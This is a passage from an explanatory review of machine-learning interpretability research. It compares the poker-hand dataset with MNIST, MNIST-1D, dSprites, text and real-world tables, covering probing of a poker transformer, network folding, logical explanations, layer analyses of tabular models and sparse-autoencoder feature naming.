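Fu and colleagues also trained transformers with 300 million parameters only on addition. The tokenizer, which divides text into units for the model, gave every number up to 999 its own unit and split longer numbers into groups of three digits. With numbers of up to nine digits, the networks developed clear periodic features. Each group in the answer is a sum modulo 1,000 (including any carry), so splitting numbers this way makes addition a modular task.

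With numbers small enough to fit in one unit, there are only 500,500 possible sums. Even on this enumerable task, the networks learned different features depending on the training algorithm and the random starting weights. With one training algorithm, one of two runs learned to generalise while the other never did. This suggests that integer and one-hot codes for poker hands could lead networks of the same size to learn different algorithms.

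A broader comparison also found that results from small transformers may not hold for large ones. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) checked seven theories about which tasks are easy or hard for transformers against the performance of small transformers and language models. The language models behaved differently from small transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks, so the architecture alone cannot explain the language models' abilities.

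Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy. Theorists often predict that a task will be easy because someone has designed weights that solve it, but training may not find those weights. It may not find the weights of the hand-built poker network either.

### Reading the hand inside a poker transformer

*Emergent World Beliefs* provides the closest comparison with the geometry of the poker networks. It examines a transformer with 87 million parameters, about 7,000 times as many as one of Keup and Helias's networks. The transformer learned to fill in missing items in text records of more than two million simulated Texas Hold'em games, each listing the cards and the players' actions. Unlike the networks trained on the UCI file, it never received the name of the hand as a label to predict.

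The researchers trained separate probes on each layer to identify the type of hand. One kind was linear, and the other had a hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They tested the probes on games that neither the network nor the probes had seen.

Common hands would have dominated these tests, so the researchers limited the number of examples per class to the 40th percentile of the class counts. Suppose the four classes had 50,000, 40,000, 5,000 and 2,000 examples. With the usual interpolation, the limit would be 12,000, so the two largest classes would shrink to 12,000 each and the others would stay the same. The classes would still be unequal, and a probe that always chose one of the two largest would be right 39% of the time.

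The linear probe was correct about 80% of the time and the nonlinear probe about 98%. Accuracy was highest in the early layers. *Emergent World Beliefs* presents these results as evidence that the network developed an internal representation of poker hands rather than merely memorising statistics.

The 98% is difficult to interpret because the nonlinear probe could learn to work out the hand itself, even from a layer that only recorded which cards were visible. The probe has a hidden ReLU layer followed by a weighted sum, the same structure that finds every rank match in the hand-built network. The linear probe is less able to work out the hand itself, so its 80% is better evidence that the layer had already combined the cards. However, the paper does not report scores for an untrained copy of the network, which would show how much of the 80% came from training.

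In the plots of the activations, hands of the same type formed clusters. Pairs formed several, which the researchers suggest correspond to pairs of different ranks. These clusters could also appear because hands that share cards have similar text.

Even a perfect probe score would not show that the network uses the type of hand when it predicts an action. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues could read a circle of months from the activations for the name of the month, but the addition in layer 18 did not use it. A researcher with only the probe results could easily have concluded that the model adds by moving around that circle.

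To test whether the network uses the information the probe detects, researchers would have to change the activations. For example, they could make the probe detect three of a kind instead of a pair, then check whether the network predicts that the player will bet more. Earlier researchers ran this kind of test on a transformer trained on the board game Othello, and according to *Emergent World Beliefs*, changing the network's record of a square reliably changed the moves it predicted. An appendix to the paper lists similar edits as part of its own programme, but the paper reports no results from editing the type of hand.

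### Folding remains untested at this scale

The poker transformer study and the addition studies do not repeat Keup and Helias's folding measurements. *Emergent World Beliefs* uses PCA for two-dimensional plots, but it does not count directions before and after a nonlinear function, compare tuning curves with those of random neurons, or silence neurons with large dips. Its results therefore neither support nor contradict the idea that larger poker networks fold their inputs.

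A transformer of this type has room for folds. Each block of GPT-2, the design the researchers used, expands 768 numbers into 3,072 neurons. It adds the result to its input instead of replacing the input, so measurements would have to focus on what happens inside each block. Where the poker networks use ReLUs, GPT-2 uses a smooth function, which would turn a sharp fold into a gradual bend.

Widening the original poker networks would be an easier first step. With 10,000 neurons in the first hidden layer instead of 100, the typical folding angle would rise from about 72 degrees to about 88, so a neuron at 60 degrees would be easy to notice. But the task would stay the same, as in Ootani's experiment, so clear folds in a wider poker classifier would not show that networks trained on text also fold their inputs.

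## What is gained and lost against image, language and real-world tabular data?

Poker hands differ from images, text and real-world tables in more than size. In the comparison below, MNIST means the 70,000 handwritten digits that Naitzat and colleagues used, and real-world tables are records such as patients' measurements or census answers.

| | Poker-hand | MNIST | Natural language | Real-world tables |
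|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 311,875,200 ordered hands | About 10²³⁶, even with only black and white pixels | About 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens | From a few thousand to infinitely many |
| Known rule | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| Label noise | None, if a correct program assigns the labels | Some handwriting is ambiguous | Several next words may be acceptable | Common: identical rows can have different outcomes |
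| Spatial or sequential structure | None, since card order is irrelevant | Neighbouring pixels form strokes | Word order matters | Usually none |
| Cost of one training run | Minutes | Under a minute for a small network | Up to months for a large model | Usually seconds or minutes |
| Suitable architecture | Fully connected | Convolutional | Transformer | Boosted trees or a tabular foundation model |

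Training one of Keup and Helias's poker networks takes over 7 trillion operations, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. *Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) states that a strong MNIST classifier can be trained in less than a minute. The leading vision, text and game-playing models of the time could take months to train and use hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of electricity.

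### How large are the other input spaces?

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. With the usual 256 shades of grey there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of ten-token strings is

50,000¹⁰ = 9.8 × 10⁴⁶

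or about 10⁴⁷. A computer that tested a billion inputs per second would get through every ordered poker hand in a third of a second, but the ten-token strings would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years.

Only very small pieces of images and text can be enumerated. A single row of 28 black or white pixels has 268,435,456 possible patterns, slightly fewer than the number of ordered poker hands. There are 2.5 billion strings of two tokens.

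Most of the 10²³⁶ images look like random specks, so it might be enough to list only those that show a digit, but nobody has an exact rule for identifying them.

### What poker-hand leaves out

In an image, nearby pixels form a stroke or an edge, and the same stroke can appear in many places. Convolutional networks build in both facts, since each filter looks at a small patch (locality) and uses the same weights everywhere (shared filters). A poker network could share weights too, as the hand-built network does when it applies the same three-neuron comparison to all ten pairs of cards. But poker has no equivalent of neighbouring pixels, so the network has to compare distant cards as well as adjacent ones.

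Greydanus measured how much these built-in assumptions help, using an artificial dataset called MNIST-1D. Each example starts as one of ten 12-number patterns that resemble the digits 0 to 9 when plotted. A program pads the pattern, shifts and rescales it at random, adds noise and a slope, and reduces the result to 40 numbers. Greydanus trained several kinds of model on 4,000 examples, then repeated the training after shuffling the 40 positions.

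| Dataset | Linear classifier | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | GRU (reads the numbers in sequence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| MNIST-1D | 32% | 68% | 94% | 91% |
| MNIST-1D, shuffled | 32% | 68% | 56% | 57% |

Shuffling lowered the convolutional network's score by 38 points but did not affect the fully connected network, which has separate weights for every position, so their order makes no difference. The convolutional network then scored below the fully connected one, so assuming locality does harm when the data has none. Poker-hand also lacks locality, so it cannot be used to test Keup and Helias's expectation that convolutional filters fold image patches.

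Poker labels also change abruptly. Take a hand with one pair and swap a random card for one of the 47 cards not in the hand. Swapping one of the paired cards destroys the pair for 36 of the 47 replacements, and swapping one of the other three improves the hand for 8 of them. The label therefore changes with probability

(2 × 36 + 3 × 8) / (5 × 47) = 41%

Changing one pixel of a handwritten digit almost never changes which digit it is, so an image classifier can do well by giving similar images the same label. When Greydanus plotted MNIST with similar images close together, the digits formed ten clear clusters. But Cambronero found that copying the labels of similar rows worked badly on poker-hand.

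Poker also has little hierarchy. The hand-built network uses only two hidden layers, one to find matches and distances and one to combine them. In an image of a street, edges form shapes, shapes form wheels and windows, and these form cars, so it is more useful for a network to build up its answer over many layers.

Text contains an enormous number of facts that no rule predicts, and poker has none. A language model has to learn separately which river a particular village stands on, perhaps from a single sentence. Four aces are also rare, but a network that can count equal ranks can recognize them without having seen them before.

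Text may also require a network to represent more features than it has neurons. A feature is any property the network keeps track of, such as whether a sentence is a question or mentions a city. A network can store these features in overlapping groups of neurons if only a few of them matter at a time, and a single neuron will then respond to several unrelated features. The hand-built poker network needs only 53 neurons in total, so a network with 100 neurons in each layer has little need to do this. If its neurons are easy to interpret, that is weak evidence that a language model's neurons will be too.

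### What images and text leave out

Researchers lose the exact target when they use images or text instead of poker hands. A network that classifies a flush as "nothing" is wrong by the rules of poker, but classifying a badly written 4 as a 9 may be reasonable because the digit is ambiguous.

MNIST-1D doesn't fully solve this. A program generated each example from a known digit, but there is no known rule for getting the digit back from the 40 numbers, and noise and distortion can make it hard to recover. A human expert scored 96%, and both the human and the convolutional network had the most trouble with 2s and 7s. It is unclear how much of the network's 6% error was avoidable. The human score is not an upper limit, since Greydanus reports that the network can exceed it with more training examples.

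Researchers also lose exact symmetries like those of card order and suit names, so they cannot be certain which inputs share a label. A handwritten 6 presumably keeps its label when rotated slightly, but a half turn makes it a 9, and there is no exact angle at which it stops being a 6. Researchers need to know which inputs share a label to test whether a layer merges them.

Finally, no test set of images or sentences can cover every possible input.

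### The case for small scientific datasets

Greydanus compares small datasets to fruit flies, which geneticists studied long before they could sequence the human genome. MNIST has served a similar purpose in machine learning, where techniques such as dropout and convolutional networks began as experiments on it or on similar small tasks. Greydanus proposed MNIST-1D as a replacement because most models now score about the same on MNIST, its 784 columns make some experiments slow, and researchers can't easily change how noisy or distorted its digits are.

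In one experiment, Greydanus looked for a "lottery ticket", a small part of a network that trains at least as well as the whole. The method is to train a network, remove its smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and train again. Greydanus removed 92% of the weights this way. The remaining network kept its advantage when every sequence was reversed, which keeps neighbours together, but shuffling harmed its performance much more. In its first layer, the surviving weights were next to each other more often than chance would predict. Pruning had apparently given the network some of the locality that a convolutional network has from the start. The experiment took two days of a researcher's time. It could not have produced this result on poker-hand, because that dataset's columns have no meaningful neighbours.

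Greydanus also studied double descent, in which test accuracy gets worse as a network grows and then improves again. Accuracy is worst near the size at which the network can just fit its training data, and Greydanus found that this size depends on the loss. With squared error, it is the number of examples times the number of classes, or 40,000 parameters for 4,000 examples and ten classes. With a log-likelihood loss, it is the number of examples alone, or 4,000 parameters. Keup and Helias's poker networks had 12,210 parameters for about a million rows, far below the threshold for either loss.

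A third result did not transfer. Greydanus used MNIST-1D to learn a new activation function, which beat ReLU and several others on that dataset. Convolutional networks that used it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had only average final test loss. Greydanus suspects that learning the function on larger models and datasets would improve it, but has not shown this.

*Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (Greydanus and Kobak, 2024) added an experiment on learning without labels and reported that all the experiments run within minutes. *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (2026) still used the dataset to compare architectures. Greydanus does not argue against large-scale research, and wanted to see whether lottery tickets in large networks also develop local connections.

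### Images from a complete list

Images can have exact labels and complete coverage if a program draws them from a short list of properties. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, drew a white square, ellipse or heart in six sizes, at 40 angles and in 32 × 32 positions. That makes

3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280

images, and the dataset contains every combination once. Its purpose is to test whether a network that learns without labels represents size, angle and position separately, a property that researchers call disentanglement.

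dSprites keeps the locality that poker lacks, and a researcher can run a network on the whole set. It is exhaustive only for these properties, though. Each image has 64 × 64 black or white pixels, so about 10¹²³³ images are possible and nearly all of them are missing.

Some of the angle labels also describe identical images, although Matthey and colleagues say they chose the values so that all the images would differ. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so forty evenly spaced angles around a full turn must repeat some images. If the angles are 9 degrees apart, the square repeats every ten steps. If they include both 0 and 360 degrees, the first and last images are the same for every shape. *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022) avoided the ambiguity by using only angles below 90 degrees. The repeats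 would not affect a network that names the shape, but one that reports the angle might face more than one correct answer.

Other datasets follow the same plan with richer scenes. 3D Shapes, which *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) used alongside dSprites, combines floor, wall and object colours with sizes, shapes and angles to make 480,000 images. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) describes versions of dSprites that place the shapes on random noise or on patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*. These versions are not exhaustive, because each combination appears on only one of many possible backgrounds, but they let a researcher check whether a finding from the clean images still holds after one specific complication is added.

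### Proofs about inputs that nobody can list

Enumeration is not the only route to certainty. A logical explanation is a condition on the inputs that provably guarantees the network's answer, even if infinitely many inputs satisfy it. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons:

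h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

The network's scores for its two classes are h₁ − 4h₂ and −h₁ + 4h₂. For the input (1, 1, 3), the preactivations are 5 and −3, so only the first neuron is active and the network predicts class 1, with scores of 5 and −5. As long as the neurons stay in these states, the scores are 2x₁ + x₃ and −(2x₁ + x₃), so the network predicts class 1 for every input with 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃. These two inequalities explain the prediction by relating the columns to each other, which a separate range for each column could not do.

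In a larger network, a solver may have to consider both states of every ReLU. A network with 14 layers of 50 neurons has about 10²¹¹ combinations of states. Kolárik and colleagues reduced the work by fixing neurons in the states they have for the chosen input and adding those states to the explanation as conditions. They compared several versions of this method on 100 inputs from each dataset.

| Dataset | Input columns | Depth of networks, in layers | Time limit per explanation |
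|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack risk | 13 | 1 to 8 | 5 minutes |
| Obesity | 15 | 1 to 8 | 5 minutes |
| MNIST | 784 | 1 to 14 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 1 to 14 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 3,072 | 1 to 14 | 15 minutes |

An earlier method without fixed neurons never finished on heart-attack networks deeper than four layers. Fixing every neuron was fastest for the medical tables and the traffic signs but timed out on deeper MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, so running time did not depend only on the number of input features. A hybrid usually came first or second. It fixed every neuron except those whose states changed between the chosen input and a slightly altered input that the network classified differently. More methods timed out with 200 neurons per layer than with 50.

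The explanation for one input can be a formula of up to hundreds of megabytes. VeriX, an older tool, produces explanations of a few kilobytes, but they give only separate limits for individual columns. Kolárik and colleagues rely on other programs to turn their formulas into something a person can use, such as a picture of how far each pixel could darken without changing the answer.

These proofs guarantee what the network will output, but not that the output is correct. A network that incorrectly predicts a patient's risk has explanations just as valid as those of an accurate one. For poker, the known rule could be used to check correctness, but the proofs would also cover inputs that aren't real hands. Fixing every neuron restricts an explanation to a single linear region, which might contain infinitely many inputs with fractional card values and only one real hand. Running the network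 on every hand covers exactly the inputs that matter.

### Following a prediction through the layers

Researchers can see how a prediction develops on a real-world table without knowing what each layer should compute. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) examined six tabular foundation models, including three versions of TabPFN, on 49 two-class tasks from real-world benchmarks.

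In one experiment, researchers stopped a model after each layer and passed its activations to the decoder, the part that produces the prediction. The original decoder often did badly on early layers, but a copy trained further for that layer could already predict well. Representations of different classes also tended to move apart with depth. Skipping an early layer did the most damage in most models. When they skipped a middle or late layer, the layers after it often made up for the loss.

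Rezaei Balef and colleagues concluded that later layers mostly repeat and refine similar work. To test this, they trained one small model with six different layers and another that applied a single layer up to six times. The two performed almost equally well, although the second had a fifth as many parameters. A model that applied one layer once was clearly worse.

Like language models, the tabular models depend heavily on their early layers, but swapping two layers harms them more and removing the last layer harms them less. Rezaei Balef and colleagues suggest that differences in training may contribute. A language model can memorise from its training text that Paris is in France, but the artificial tables used to train most tabular models contain no such facts.

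The study can't show which intermediate facts the layers compute, because nobody knows which facts a correct solution to most of these tables would need. In a poker task, a researcher could test whether a model finds the matching cards in one layer and classifies the hand in a later one. Rezaei Balef and colleagues also left open when a task needs more depth, and suggested studying this with controlled benchmarks of varying complexity. Beck and colleagues' small decks could provide such benchmarks. The full poker-hand task would be a poor place to start, because the two tabular foundation models that Zeng and colleagues tested on it did not infer the rule.

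### Feature names without an answer key

Researchers who study language models often use a sparse autoencoder to separate features that share neurons. The autoencoder is an extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from new features, only a few of which should be active at once. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) used one on networks trained on seven tables, then made each prediction a weighted sum of the new features.

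This had little effect on accuracy. On Adult, a table of census records for predicting income, macro F1 was 0.795, compared with 0.796 for the ordinary network and 0.815 for XGBoost. On Spambase, a table for recognising unwanted email, it was 0.948, compared with 0.945 for the ordinary network and 0.957 for XGBoost.

To name a feature, Elhadri and colleagues collected the training rows that activated it most strongly and had a program search for a short rule that described them. They required every row that fitted the rule to belong to the group, but the rule did not have to cover the whole group. These are three of the features from Adult:

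| Strongly activating rows | Rule | Share of those rows covered |
|---|---|---|
| 15,294 | Not married, education code below 13, capital gain at most 8,028 | 76% |
| 978 | Female, aged 18 or under, works at most 24 hours a week | 24% |
| 226 | Not in the "other relative" category, capital gain above 26,532 | 82% |

The label "young women who work part-time" would be misleading for the second feature, because 76% of the rows that activate it don't fit that description. Those rows might have something in common that the program could not express, or the feature might mix several unrelated groups. Income has no exact rule that could settle which is true. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are incomplete and that some features get no rule at all. A prediction on Adult also involves about 29 active features on average, so a reader has to consider many partial descriptions at once.

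A poker network would allow a stricter test. Suppose that one feature was active exactly when the first two cards had equal ranks. The researcher could confirm this on every hand, but the naming program would probably leave the feature unnamed, even though its meaning is simple. The program's rules apply to single columns, so each could describe only one matching rank, such as two nines, and would cover a thirteenth of the hands on which the feature was active. Elhadri and colleagues discarded rules that covered less than a fifth of a group.

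### Which data suit which question?

| Research question | Suitable data | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does an account of a network hold for every input? | Poker-hand or a smaller card task | A computer can list and label all the inputs |
| What do locality and shared filters contribute? | MNIST-1D | Shuffling removes the locality without changing the values |
| Do convolutional layers fold or merge their inputs? | dSprites | The images have spatial structure and a complete list |
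| How does a network store many unrelated facts? | Text | No short rule can replace the facts |
| Does an explanation help someone who works with imperfect records? | Real-world tables | The errors and missing information are part of the problem |

Some questions need more than one kind of data. For example, a researcher could first test a method for naming features on poker-hand, where a wrong name is easy to detect, then apply it to the Adult census dataset and ask people who know that data whether the names are useful.

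Keup and Helias's two-peaked tuning curves might come from the integer card codes, which can produce several peaks by themselves. MNIST-1D would help test this because its values vary continuously. If trained networks showed a gap near 0 on both datasets and untrained networks showed it on neither, the card codes would no longer be a good explanation for the gap.
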